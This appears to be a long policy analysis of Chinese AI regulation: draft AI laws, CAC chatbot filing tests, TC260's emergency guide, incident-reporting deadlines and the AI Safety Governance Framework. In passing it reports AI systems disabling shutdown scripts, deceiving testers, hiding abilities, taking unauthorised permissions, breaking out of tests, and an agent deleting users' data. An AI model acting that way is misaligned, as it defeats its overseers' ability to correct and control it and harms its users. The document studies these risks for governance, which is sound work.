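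This approach suits loss of control better than misuse. The measures of cognition include human takeover and limits on behaviour, and Sun wants the grading to cover research, development and testing as well as deployment. But a model that gives a terrorist accurate help with a virus is dangerous because it does the task well. A ban on such uses would make the terrorist's conduct illegal without specifying how the developer should test the model or when to withhold it. Sun's approach also conflicts with using computing power or raw ability as the main trigger for extra duties.

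A June 2026 essay on the same theory, *中國人工智能立法* in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century (二十一世紀), mentions fears that AI could dominate people. It warns that calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation can let "risk anxiety" take over.

Much of the Zhejiang scheme is unfinished. Sun said the team still has to work out how to test cognition, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the results should affect liability under existing law. Red Star News reported nothing on the size of fines, incident deadlines or open-source models.

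### The *Science* article

In October 2025 Zhou and Zhang, the lead drafters of the two early proposals, co-wrote an article on Chinese AI regulation in *Science* with Zhu Yue of Tongji University, Fu Hongyu of Alibaba, Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and others. According to AI Safety in China, they want China to simplify and harmonise its existing rules, possibly through a single AI law.

Much of Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) defends the present system, whose six "pillars" include exemptions for research and open source. A developer can post a model on a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face without filing it with the regulator, unless the developer also offers the model as a public service. According to the article, the system has encouraged open-source innovation while keeping the risks under control.

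They also see a limit to this. AI Safety in China quotes them warning of possible "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models and calling for "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. They ask Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in showing that frontier systems are safe. Neither account mentions a threshold, a mandatory test or a body that could block a release.

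Alibaba and DeepSeek both release open models and benefit from the exemption, so their employees' praise for it is weak evidence that it is safe. The employees' call for caution is more credible, since it could lead to rules that cost their employers money. That call also suggests that Zhang might no longer defend the blanket exemption in her own group's 2024 draft, at least for frontier models. The government may find it harder to change its position because it promotes open models both at home and abroad.

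### One general law or many small ones

The *Science* paper raised a single law only as a possibility, and Chinese scholars disagree about whether it is time for one. *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a journal forum that included several of the early drafters, appeared with an editor's note saying that most academics by then favoured faster AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and detailed rules.

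In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), Wang Yi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues for a single AI law. Wang contends that provisions scattered across many laws lack a common purpose, so some matters go unregulated while others fall under several agencies. Frontier AI is a fairly good example of the gaps, since the generative AI measures do not cover models that stay in the laboratory.

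A general law could also put one agency in charge. Under the Model AI Law, the National AI Office would issue permits, run the warning system and organise the emergency response. In the Scholars' Proposal, the "main oversight departments" include every department with AI duties, so a company whose AI agent had damaged both a hospital and a bank might first have to find out which one to contact. But the Model AI Law would make its single office responsible for developing AI as well as controlling it, and officials whose success depended on fast growth might hesitate to refuse a permit.

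Zhang's group wrote a general law, but she wants small, targeted rules to come first. In *Progressive AI regulation*, a China Daily essay, Zhang (2026) describes how regulators stepped in each time an application began to cause "tangible social concerns". She thinks this lets the rules keep pace with the technology.

Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same institute as Wang, gave Legal Daily further reasons for this order. AI's uses differ so much between industries that a law covering them all could become a list of empty principles, and court cases and local experiments can show what works in the meantime. Zhi would have legislators pass a national law once they understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how current rules perform. Stronger objections appeared in two state media articles in April 2026, which AI Safety in China summarised. They called a unified law premature or inadvisable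 because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

The step-by-step approach has worked reasonably well for harms that start small. Regulators could learn from many minor cases of deepfakes and emotional dependence on chatbots before they wrote rules. There might be no minor cases before a frontier model helps someone build a biological weapon, so waiting for visible harm is a poor way to decide when to regulate such models. But a threshold written into a rigid general law in 2027 could be out of date a year later.

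Whichever side prevails, agencies would probably need a statute to inspect unreleased models, given the limits on the CAC's own rules. Even Zhi wants filing and safety assessment to move eventually from departmental rules to a higher level of law. A short law in the Nanjing style could give agencies the power to inspect and leave the thresholds to rules they can update quickly. It would also fit the NDRC's November promise of a "foundational" law, though the government has not said it is using the Nanjing draft or any other.

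## How China registers generative AI services

The CAC already decides which chatbots companies may offer to the Chinese public, while scholars still argue about permits in a future AI law. Its power comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI, which it issued in 2023 with six other agencies, including the NDRC and MIIT. Before launch, a company normally has to test its chatbot against a national standard, let officials test it too, and wait for a filing number. The CAC had issued more than 1,200 of these numbers by the end of October 2026, which provides a fair amount of evidence about how the state uses this power.

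### Which services need a filing

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translated by AGORA) cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 17 sets the filing rule for services that could sway or organise large numbers of people. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 and reported in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the rule applies in practice to nearly every public chatbot and image generator. Industry insiders also suggested that officials sometimes include products meant only for business customers.

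A company that runs its own model needs a full filing (备案) with the central CAC. An app that only passes its users' questions to a model someone else has filed needs a simpler registration (登记) with the local CAC office.

A travel agency whose app calls a filed model over the internet would probably need only the local registration. But if the agency downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own servers, it would probably need a full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a page by the consultancy AppInChina. A company that changes a model's parameters would probably need one too.

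### The company's own tests

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own chatbot. Its first big task is a security self-assessment, and the main yardstick is the recommended national standard on generative AI services, in force since November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. In the translation, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), they break down like this:

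| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial breaches | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Personal rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation, privacy | 20 |
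| Accuracy and reliability in sensitive services | 2 | Medical answers that contradict basic science | 20 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 0 | None | None |

Political and social content, counted broadly to include discrimination, accounts for 17 of the 31 risks. No item covers dangerous capabilities, though some, such as those on terrorism or harm to health, might apply to a chatbot that gave out a recipe for a nerve agent. The company does not have to ask the chatbot for such a recipe or assess how good its answer would be.

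The checks start with the training data. The company samples each source before collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters what it has collected. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images, at least 96 per cent must be clean.

To test the finished model, the company writes at least 2,000 questions and updates them at least once a month. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software checks its answers to at least 1,000. In both checks, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

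Another test covers which questions the chatbot refuses to answer. The company must prepare at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and test it on at least 300 of each. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second group must include questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

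The company can do all of this itself. It may hire an outside agency, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, cites insiders who said almost nobody did under the 2024 draft. Self-assessment leaves some room for cheating, for instance by hiding non-compliant training data. Meeting the numbers in the standard is not always enough. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, said that provincial CAC offices often want higher scores, and recommended at least 5,000 questions and a refusal rate of 97 per cent.

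### Review by the CAC

The company also has to complete the older algorithm filing introduced by the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Bit Wise's sources described this as largely a formality, but the filing for generative AI is much harder.

According to Guangzhou's official guide, a company gets a form from the provincial CAC office, prepares its documents and sets up test accounts. The documents include the security assessment, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Provincial officials check the documents and test the chatbot themselves. If they are not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and applies again. Once they are satisfied, they send the application to the central CAC, which reviews both the documents and the technology again before issuing a registration number.

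The company must give officials some accounts with its extra moderation rules switched on and others with them switched off, so they can compare what users would see with what the chatbot produces without those rules. This is more access than an ordinary customer gets, though it is still through a chat window or a programming interface. The guide does not mention handing over the model's parameters.

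The CAC has not published what it tests for. All the insiders who talked to Bit Wise expected content to be its top priority, and some lawyers said that the agency had outsourced the testing but did not say to whom. Practice also varied between companies and changed every few months. A company cannot really fail, because it can keep adjusting its model and trying again, but it might have to do so for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate the rejection rate.

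### After launch

Once the Guangzhou company has its number, it must display the number and the model's name prominently in the app or on its product page. It also needs enough staff to monitor the service. It must screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. The standard's reference methods include a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company should update every week.

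If the company finds that its chatbot has produced illegal content, Article 14 of the Measures requires it to stop and remove the content, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. It must also report users who break the law with the service. The article sets no deadline in hours or days, and it would not clearly cover a model that broke out of a test environment without producing illegal content for anyone. TC260's non-binding emergency guide grades a wider range of incidents.

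A major update requires another safety assessment, which the company carries out itself. The standard does not define a major update. In principle, a company could file a weak model and later replace it with a much more capable one that it had judged to be safe. The CAC could still step in, because Article 19 requires companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help.

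Article 21 leaves most penalties to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order a correction. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. For services based abroad, the CAC can ask other agencies to block access.

The number of approved services has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 full filings and 105 local registrations at the end of 2024. By the end of June 2025 there were 439 filings and 233 registrations, according to MLex (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest official count, 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026. The CAC accepted 133 of those filings in September and October.

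Figures on punishment are much harder to find. The Legal 500 describes a nationwide CAC campaign that began in April 2026 and targeted unfiled services, weak security review, poor management of training data, missing labels, and false or harmful content. In June the CAC opened a platform where the public can report violations. The Legal 500 gives no number of cases, fines or suspensions for the campaign or the platform, so it is hard to tell how often companies that skip the procedure get caught.

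### What the rules leave out

Article 2 exempts AI that the public in mainland China cannot use, however capable the model is. A laboratory could train a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than any human expert, run a thousand of its own agents on it, and launch it abroad first, all without filing anything under the Measures.

In January 2024, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had approval. That May, the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models and estimated that about 45 per cent had registered. The rest had not necessarily broken any rules, because models not offered to the public were exempt, as they still are. Research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

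Under the exemption for open models, which the *Science* article praised, the CAC might not check a model until a company builds a public chatbot on it. By then, anyone could have downloaded the original.

### Is China lenient towards its AI industry?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (not Zhang Linghan, who was behind the 2024 draft law) thinks the rules are much gentler than they look. In early 2024, she argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that they offered the public little protection and served mainly to signal to investors, officials and courts that Beijing wanted the industry to grow.

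Much of Zhang's evidence comes from changes to the Measures. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have made companies ensure that AI content was true, and given them three months to retrain a model that produced illegal content. The final version, published in July 2023, required only "effective measures" to improve accuracy and dropped the retraining deadline. It also added the exemption for services that the public cannot use. Zhang reads the changes as a victory for the agencies that promote AI over those that wanted strict controls. She also points out that the government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to hold them back.

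Zhang's account of the approval process is less convincing. She reported, from interviews in December 2023, that many companies no longer needed a licence and only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan concluded nearly the opposite, that officials treated registration as a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Interviews by Bit Wise a few months later found repeated testing before launch, which supports Sheehan's account. The two accounts may describe different companies. The lawyers Zhang interviewed could have been thinking of apps built on filed models, which now register locally, while Sheehan's description fits companies with their own models.

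Some of her other evidence is out of date. She wrote that nobody had yet used the AI rules to hold a Chinese company liable for infringement. Since then, a court in Hangzhou has held that an AI platform can share liability for copyright infringement if it profits from the infringement and fails to take reasonable steps against it, according to The Legal 500. Officials have also kept making rules. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reported that a government research centre counted about 20 AI-related regulations between June 2025 and September 2026.

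Still, the controls have not prevented fast growth. According to the same report, China had more than 700 million generative AI users in June 2026, up 98 million in six months. Zhang's main worry also still applies. She expects the government to act forcefully once there is a crisis, but perhaps too late to reverse the damage easily. The state is fairly strict about what public chatbots may say but lenient about much else, and she thinks the danger is greatest in research, industrial uses and other areas that the Measures don't cover.

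### Safety as control of speech

Some critics argue that Chinese AI "safety" regulation is mainly control of speech. They point out that a service must file if it can influence the public, whatever the model's abilities. A developer must therefore file a mediocre chatbot with a million users, but not a model that can hack into a power station if only the developer uses it. Articles 2 and 17 confirm that the filing requirement works this way.

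The critics' next premise is that the standard defines safety mostly in terms of content. They can point out that 17 of its 31 risks concern content and that none is a dangerous capability. They can also cite *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET's translation of a related draft standard. CSET's introduction notes that the draft counts censoring criticism of Party rule as part of safety, along with protecting people from physical harm.

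Nine of the 17 risks concern discrimination rather than politics. Of the eight under "socialist core values", only three are directly about protecting the state: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the country's image. Most of the other five concern things that many democracies also restrict to some extent, such as the promotion of terrorism.

The critics' third premise is that political content gets the strictest tests. The refusal questions and the keyword list have to cover only discrimination and political and social content. Each "core values" risk needs at least 200 keywords, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination and none for privacy or trade secrets. Based on similar rules in the 2024 draft, Bit Wise concluded that political censorship was the essential requirement. The insiders' expectations about the CAC's own tests also support the premise, though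 nobody outside the process has seen those tests.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the case. The 2026 campaign targeted harmful content, but also missing labels and badly managed training data, which have as much to do with fraud and privacy as with politics. The standard also requires companies to take ordinary safety and security measures, such as getting consent for personal data, checking their models for hidden backdoors and keeping the training environment separate from the one that serves users.

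As the critics say, the registration system mainly controls the content that public AI services produce, with special attention to political speech. But officials do not use the word "safety" only as a cover for censorship.

### Could the same machinery deal with frontier risk?

A common reply is that the CAC's powers matter more than the system's original purpose. The CAC gets access to a model before launch, tests it and can keep it off the market. Bit Wise suggested that such a system could become a powerful tool for governing frontier AI. Officials might only need to add test questions about viruses and cyberattacks to the existing ones about separatism.

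Companies already update their test questions every month, so the CAC could quickly ask for new ones. China's standards drafters have also considered frontier risk. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a TC260 document, mentioned malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that copies itself, though its passage on long-term risks was left out of the national standard. TC260's later safety framework covers these dangers in more detail.

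The tests would need much more than new questions, however. A 90 per cent pass mark may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a chatbot that helped with one in ten requests for a biological weapon would be a disaster. Even the stricter refusal test allows one failure in twenty. As Bit Wise noted of the draft, the question banks do not require red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to trick a model into misbehaving. They also do not measure what an AI agent can do over several hours with access to a computer, which is where many cyber risks and most loss-of-control risks would show up.

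The CAC would also need different staff, because someone who can spot a forbidden political reference may not know whether a laboratory protocol would work. In 2024, when there were 190 approved models, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was already struggling to keep up with the filings and was considering thorough checks only for high-risk models. Such a plan could free some testers for frontier models if officials ranked models by what they can do as well as by how many people they reach.

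The larger problem is that review begins when a company wants to offer a service to the public, but a model can escape or be stolen months earlier. The power to suspend a service would not help much in either case.

Officials have done little so far to make the registration system test for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 an institute under MIIT began work on a new safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will include stress tests and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which is an improvement on fixed questions. But it will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the existing standard, and none of its six dimensions, which include content safety, fairness and privacy, covers dangerous capabilities.

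China's trial measures on AI ethics may offer a better starting point. Since March 2026, they have required most AI activities to go through an ethics committee, according to The Legal 500. Outside experts may also have to review certain high-risk projects, including highly autonomous AI in settings where failure could endanger people. This requirement comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the registration standard. For most projects, though, the committee belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews.

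## The 2025 guide to AI emergency response

TC260's guide to security emergencies in generative AI services is the most detailed Chinese text on what to do when a chatbot goes wrong. It is also the most concrete part so far of the risk warning and emergency response system that the Politburo called for in April 2025. TC260 had already published a draft on 18 December 2024, took comments until the end of that month and adopted the guide on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

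TC260 wrote the guide to help companies carry out the Interim Measures on generative AI. The guide is not binding, but some of its steps, especially reporting to regulators, overlap with companies' existing duties under binding rules.

### Types of incident and levels of severity

TC260 took its categories from a 2023 national standard on cybersecurity incidents, as LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains. That standard has ten, including malicious software and equipment failure, which is probably why MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten types in the guide. AI Safety in China describes the three that matter most for a chatbot:

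- Content incidents, in which the service produces harmful or illegal material. One of the guide's examples is an AI that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data.
- Data incidents, such as leaks, or poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted material in the training data to change how the model behaves.
- Cyberattacks, such as tampering with the model or flooding the service with requests until it stops responding.

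These types can overlap. If an intruder copies user data and then alters the model so that it spreads rumours, the company has all three at once.

The company grades an incident by the importance of the affected service and data, the loss to its business, and the harm to society. Level 1, "especially major", includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Level 2, "major", includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Less serious incidents are Level 3, "significant", or Level 4, "general".

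A 2007 forerunner of the classification standard shows how such ratings can combine. It considered the system's importance and the severity of the loss together, so an especially severe loss was Level 2 for an important system and Level 3 for an ordinary one. Social harm alone could also set the level.

### Who does what in the four phases

| Phase | Management | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Write plans for each type and level of incident; set up a response team; hold training and drills | Build a knowledge base of risks, keyword lists and test questions; secure systems and data |
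| Monitoring and warning | Decide what to watch and who analyses it | Watch inputs, outputs, model parameters and network traffic; send automatic alerts |
| Response | Grade the incident, start the right plan, report to regulators | Contain the problem, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model; test before restarting |
| Review | Audit the response, share lessons, revise plans and training | Update the test questions; run simulations |

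Nearly all of this work falls to the company that provides the service, although Digital Policy Alert notes that the guide also applies to departments responsible for responding to incidents. During the response phase, the company should immediately report any incident at Level 3 or more severe to regulators, and can report a Level 4 incident in the routine way.

Some providers cannot do all the monitoring themselves. A small firm whose app sends questions to another company's model can see what users type and what the model answers, but it cannot see the model's parameters. It would depend on the model's developer to notice if someone had tampered with the parameters.

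### The disaster law behind the guide

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) traces the four phases to the Emergency Response Law, China's general statute on natural disasters, serious accidents, epidemics and other emergencies. The law's phases are prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. For a flood, that means building dykes and storing boats, watching the rivers, evacuating people, and repairing the town.

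TC260 kept this order but changed the first and last phases. The first is only "preparation", without "prevention", and the last is review instead of reconstruction. LexisNexis links the first phase to a 2017 national standard on information security incidents, the Chinese edition of an international standard. The guide therefore draws about as much on corporate IT security as on disaster law. It includes defences against intruders and leaks, but it is mostly about handling incidents, and much less about whether a company should have built or released the model.

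The Emergency Response Law ranks above a national emergency plan, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council revised in February 2025. The new version lists AI *anquan* among the things to monitor, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and the security of network data. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues see this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. By this they mean events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

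One entry in a list is weak evidence for that conclusion. The same list includes data security, and most data leaks cause no deaths. The entry does show that AI is now a concern for the whole emergency system, not only the internet regulator, but it doesn't specify which AI failures would count as emergencies.

Other agencies use the same four levels. MIIT's trial plan for data security incidents in industry, which also cites the Emergency Response Law, puts a ministry leading group in charge of the response. China does not appear to have a comparable national command for AI emergencies yet.

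### The reporting duties that bind

The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025, are compulsory, unlike the guide. They apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, including any Chinese chatbot company. In its published answers to journalists, the CAC defines an incident as an event that damages networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and that harms the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human action, a software fault or a natural disaster.

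Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out that the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information already required companies to report incidents. The CAC mainly added deadlines and a severity scale.

| Who has the incident | Who gets the first report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | The department that supervises it, and the police | 1 hour |
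| Central Party or state body | Its own cybersecurity office | 2 hours |
| Anyone else, including most AI companies | The provincial CAC | 4 hours |

The provincial CAC has one more hour to inform the national CAC if the incident is major or especially major, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. A full report on causes, damage, response and future improvements is due within 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Help's *China mandates one-hour reporting for major cybersecurity incidents*.

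Lawyers disagree about which incidents trigger the reporting deadlines. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) reads the measures as covering only incidents that are at least "relatively large", the third of the four levels. Latham & Watkins argues that the deadlines apply at every level, so a company would technically have to report even a "general" incident within four hours. A cautious company would follow the stricter reading, but if every company did, a provincial office could receive so many trivial reports that it overlooked a serious one.

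The measures leave fines to existing laws. Under the revised Cybersecurity Law, a company that neglects its security duties can be fined 500,000 to 2 million yuan (about $70,000 to $280,000) if this causes a large data leak. The maximum fine is 10 million yuan, which applies if critical infrastructure loses its main functions. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's revenue.

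Officials must punish a company more severely if it reports an incident late or hides it, and serious harm follows. They may reduce or waive the penalty if the company had taken reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time. This gives TC260's guide some indirect force, because a company that has followed the guide can more easily show that it had a proper plan.

The four-hour deadline does not cover everything in the guide. If a chatbot writes illegal content without any attack or damage to data, the company's main duty to report comes from Article 14 of the Interim Measures, which sets no deadline.

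### A data leak from the first alert to the report

Suppose a company in Chengdu runs a health chatbot with six million users. At 2:10 one morning, an unusual amount of data leaving the company's servers triggers an automatic alert. By 2:50 an engineer has confirmed that an intruder downloaded the chat histories of 1.2 million people, including their names and descriptions of their illnesses.

The response team first has to classify the incident. It is a data leak that began with a cyberattack, so the team probably needs both plans. The team closes the security hole and then grades the incident. The data are clearly important, because medical information is sensitive under Chinese law. The loss to the business is small so far, since the chatbot is still running. At three in the morning, the team can mostly only guess at the harm to society, because nobody yet knows whether the intruder will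 sell, publish or delete the data.

Under the guide, this leak is probably Level 2, because it resembles the guide's example of a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The CAC's measures go by the number of people affected. A leak of more than one million people's personal information is "relatively large", and one of more than ten million is "major". The company could reasonably put the same leak at Level 2 under the guide and one level lower under the measures. It would have to report immediately either way, but the grade may determine whether the national CAC learns of the leak that morning or later.

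The report must reach the provincial CAC by 6:10 if the four hours run from the alert, or by 6:50 if they run from the engineer's confirmation. The company can describe what it knows about the time, type, damage and countermeasures, and explain the cause later. If the leak came through a cloud supplier, the company may lose hours waiting for information. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* therefore advises companies to extend the reporting duties to their suppliers by contract.

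An incident's grade can depend as much on counting as on judgement. If many users had two accounts, the intruder's 1.2 million histories might belong to only 950,000 people. On Morgan Lewis's reading, the leak would then fall below the measures' reporting threshold, unless it qualified on other grounds. The company would still have to notify the authorities under the Personal Information Protection Law, which has no minimum number of victims. But because the company grades its own incident and has an obvious reason to prefer the lower figure, the heavier punishment for concealment is an important part of the system.

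### What companies and officials did in 2026

Police inspections suggest that some companies do not take such routines seriously. In 2026 the police inspected AI models and services that were already registered. In a statement carried by National Business Daily on 6 December, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau said the most common form of sham compliance was buying security equipment without using it and announcing rules without following them. It said most operators were still focused on stopping their models from producing unacceptable content, and had no verifiable control over where outputs and data went.

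The bureau published no figures, so it is hard to tell how many companies failed or how badly. It also did not say that it had checked them against TC260's guide, but its complaint would apply to an emergency plan that nobody had rehearsed. It warned that if a company cannot prove it carried out a rule, inspectors may use that rule as evidence of poor management, so a company that only copies the guide into its handbook could end up worse off.

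OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, was the clearest test of public warnings. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe the response. In February, MIIT warned through its software vulnerability database that OpenClaw could take unauthorised actions because of misleading instructions, faulty settings or a malicious takeover. In March, the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that the agent could misunderstand a user and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance advised organisations to monitor it in real time and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

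This was a fairly quick response to a mild case of AI acting against its users' intent. But OpenClaw was open-source software that anyone could examine, and thousands of people used it, so CNCERT did not have to rely on a company to report the problem.

A national AI monitoring platform might help, but none appears to have opened in 2026, and the state security minister was still calling for one in September. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, runs its own platform, which tests leading models for frontier risks. Its publication *AI Safety in China* announced a second version of the platform in July 2026 and reported in August that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. The platform can warn the public about models Concordia can test, but Concordia has no power to demand access to unreleased ones.

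TC260 does not appear to have revised the emergency guide or held a national drill based on it, although its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) updated the committee's broader advice. Chinese agencies have instead been helping to write international guidance on the subject. MIIT contributed to *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), a draft at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In November, Xinhua reported that China was also drafting an international standard with several other countries for responding to generative AI risks, such as deepfakes and model poisoning.

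### Could the guide work for frontier risks?

Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treated the guide as mainly a tool for controlling content. Concordia was more positive, but found that the guide mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not mention other dangerous misuse or loss of control. It argued that the guide would still build skills and communication channels that China could later use for frontier risks.

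This argument is reasonable where it concerns people and procedures. A company that has rehearsed for a data leak knows who may switch off the service at night and which official to call, and it would need the same knowledge if its chatbot started helping people write malicious software. Giving an existing team a new plan would be much faster than building a team during the emergency.

The severity scale would be harder to adapt because it is based mainly on damage. A chatbot might, for example, give one user accurate instructions for making a nerve agent without causing a data leak, a service disruption or an injury. The company could grade this as Level 4 and mention it in a routine report, while an official might count the threat to the public as social harm and grade it as Level 1. The binding measures would not settle the matter, since the chatbot has not damaged any network or data.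 TC260 would need to add a rule that grades near misses by what could have happened.

Containment would also be difficult, because suspending a service does not stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The guide shares a gap with the registration system, since both cover only services. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July 2026, a Xinhua commentary called for companies to build risk warning and emergency response into all stages of research and development. That would go well beyond TC260's 2025 guide.

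To start earlier, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose that developers adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company commits in advance to test for certain dangerous abilities and take particular steps if it finds them. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. The tests would provide the early warning, and the planned safeguards would put prevention back into the first phase.

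China already does some of the necessary testing. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on fifteen Chinese models that write code and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expert knowledge could get complete attack code. A regulator could use results like these to trigger action before anyone carried out an attack.

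Voluntary promises have a poor record, however, so the paper recommends that China make safety policies compulsory. It notes that three Chinese companies agreed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish such policies, but none had done so by December 2025. In February 2026, the American company Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

The paper's main suggestion is to make them a condition of registration with the CAC, along with tests for catastrophic risks. Registration would not cover models that stay in the laboratory, but the paper also suggests putting the duty into future legislation, which could apply to developers whether or not they offer a service to the public.

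## China's AI Safety Governance Framework and loss of control

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control, which the registration standard and the emergency guide do not. The framework is a catalogue of AI risks with advice on handling them. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, during the government's annual cybersecurity week. Version 1.0 presented loss of control as a distant possibility, but version 3.0, published in September 2026, describes models that had already disabled their own shutdown scripts.

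### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 sorted the risks in version 1.0 into three groups, and it has kept those groups ever since. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives examples of each:

- Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or decisions that nobody can explain.
- Application risks come from the way people use AI. They include deepfakes, and criminals getting hold of knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.
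- Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs, heavy use of electricity and, in the extreme case, AI that escapes human control.

The versions differ more in detail than in structure:

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | Much the same, after a sudden leap in intelligence; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle | Includes reported cases of models resisting shutdown, deceiving testers and breaking out of tests |
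| Grading | A general idea of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious | Grading principles in an appendix |
| Safety guidelines | General advice to developers, providers and users | More than 30 measures, arranged by stage of the life cycle | Guidelines by stage, and a separate framework for managing agents |

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, is the source for the first two versions' wording on loss of control. It also mentions an expert commentary on the CAC's website, which explained that the new principle in version 2.0 was meant to guard against threats to human survival. That is a clearer statement of purpose than anything in the registration rules. But version 2.0 also applies "loss of control" to weapons knowledge, so the phrase does not always refer to AI escaping human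 control.

Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Under version 2.0, developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model if something goes wrong. Companies that deploy AI should check outside tools for security flaws, and those that run it should keep logs. The technical measures also include kill switches, which would help with many faults but work only if the AI cannot interfere with them.

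### What changed in version 3.0

According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted version 3.0 of the framework under the CAC's guidance and released it on 14 September 2026. TC260 says in the preface that it updated the framework mainly because AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It also sees the beginnings of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can predict and control.

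The framework lists models whose behaviour "deviates from expectations" as an inherent risk, alongside ordinary faults such as invented facts. To finish a task, such a model might take system permissions without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's orders.

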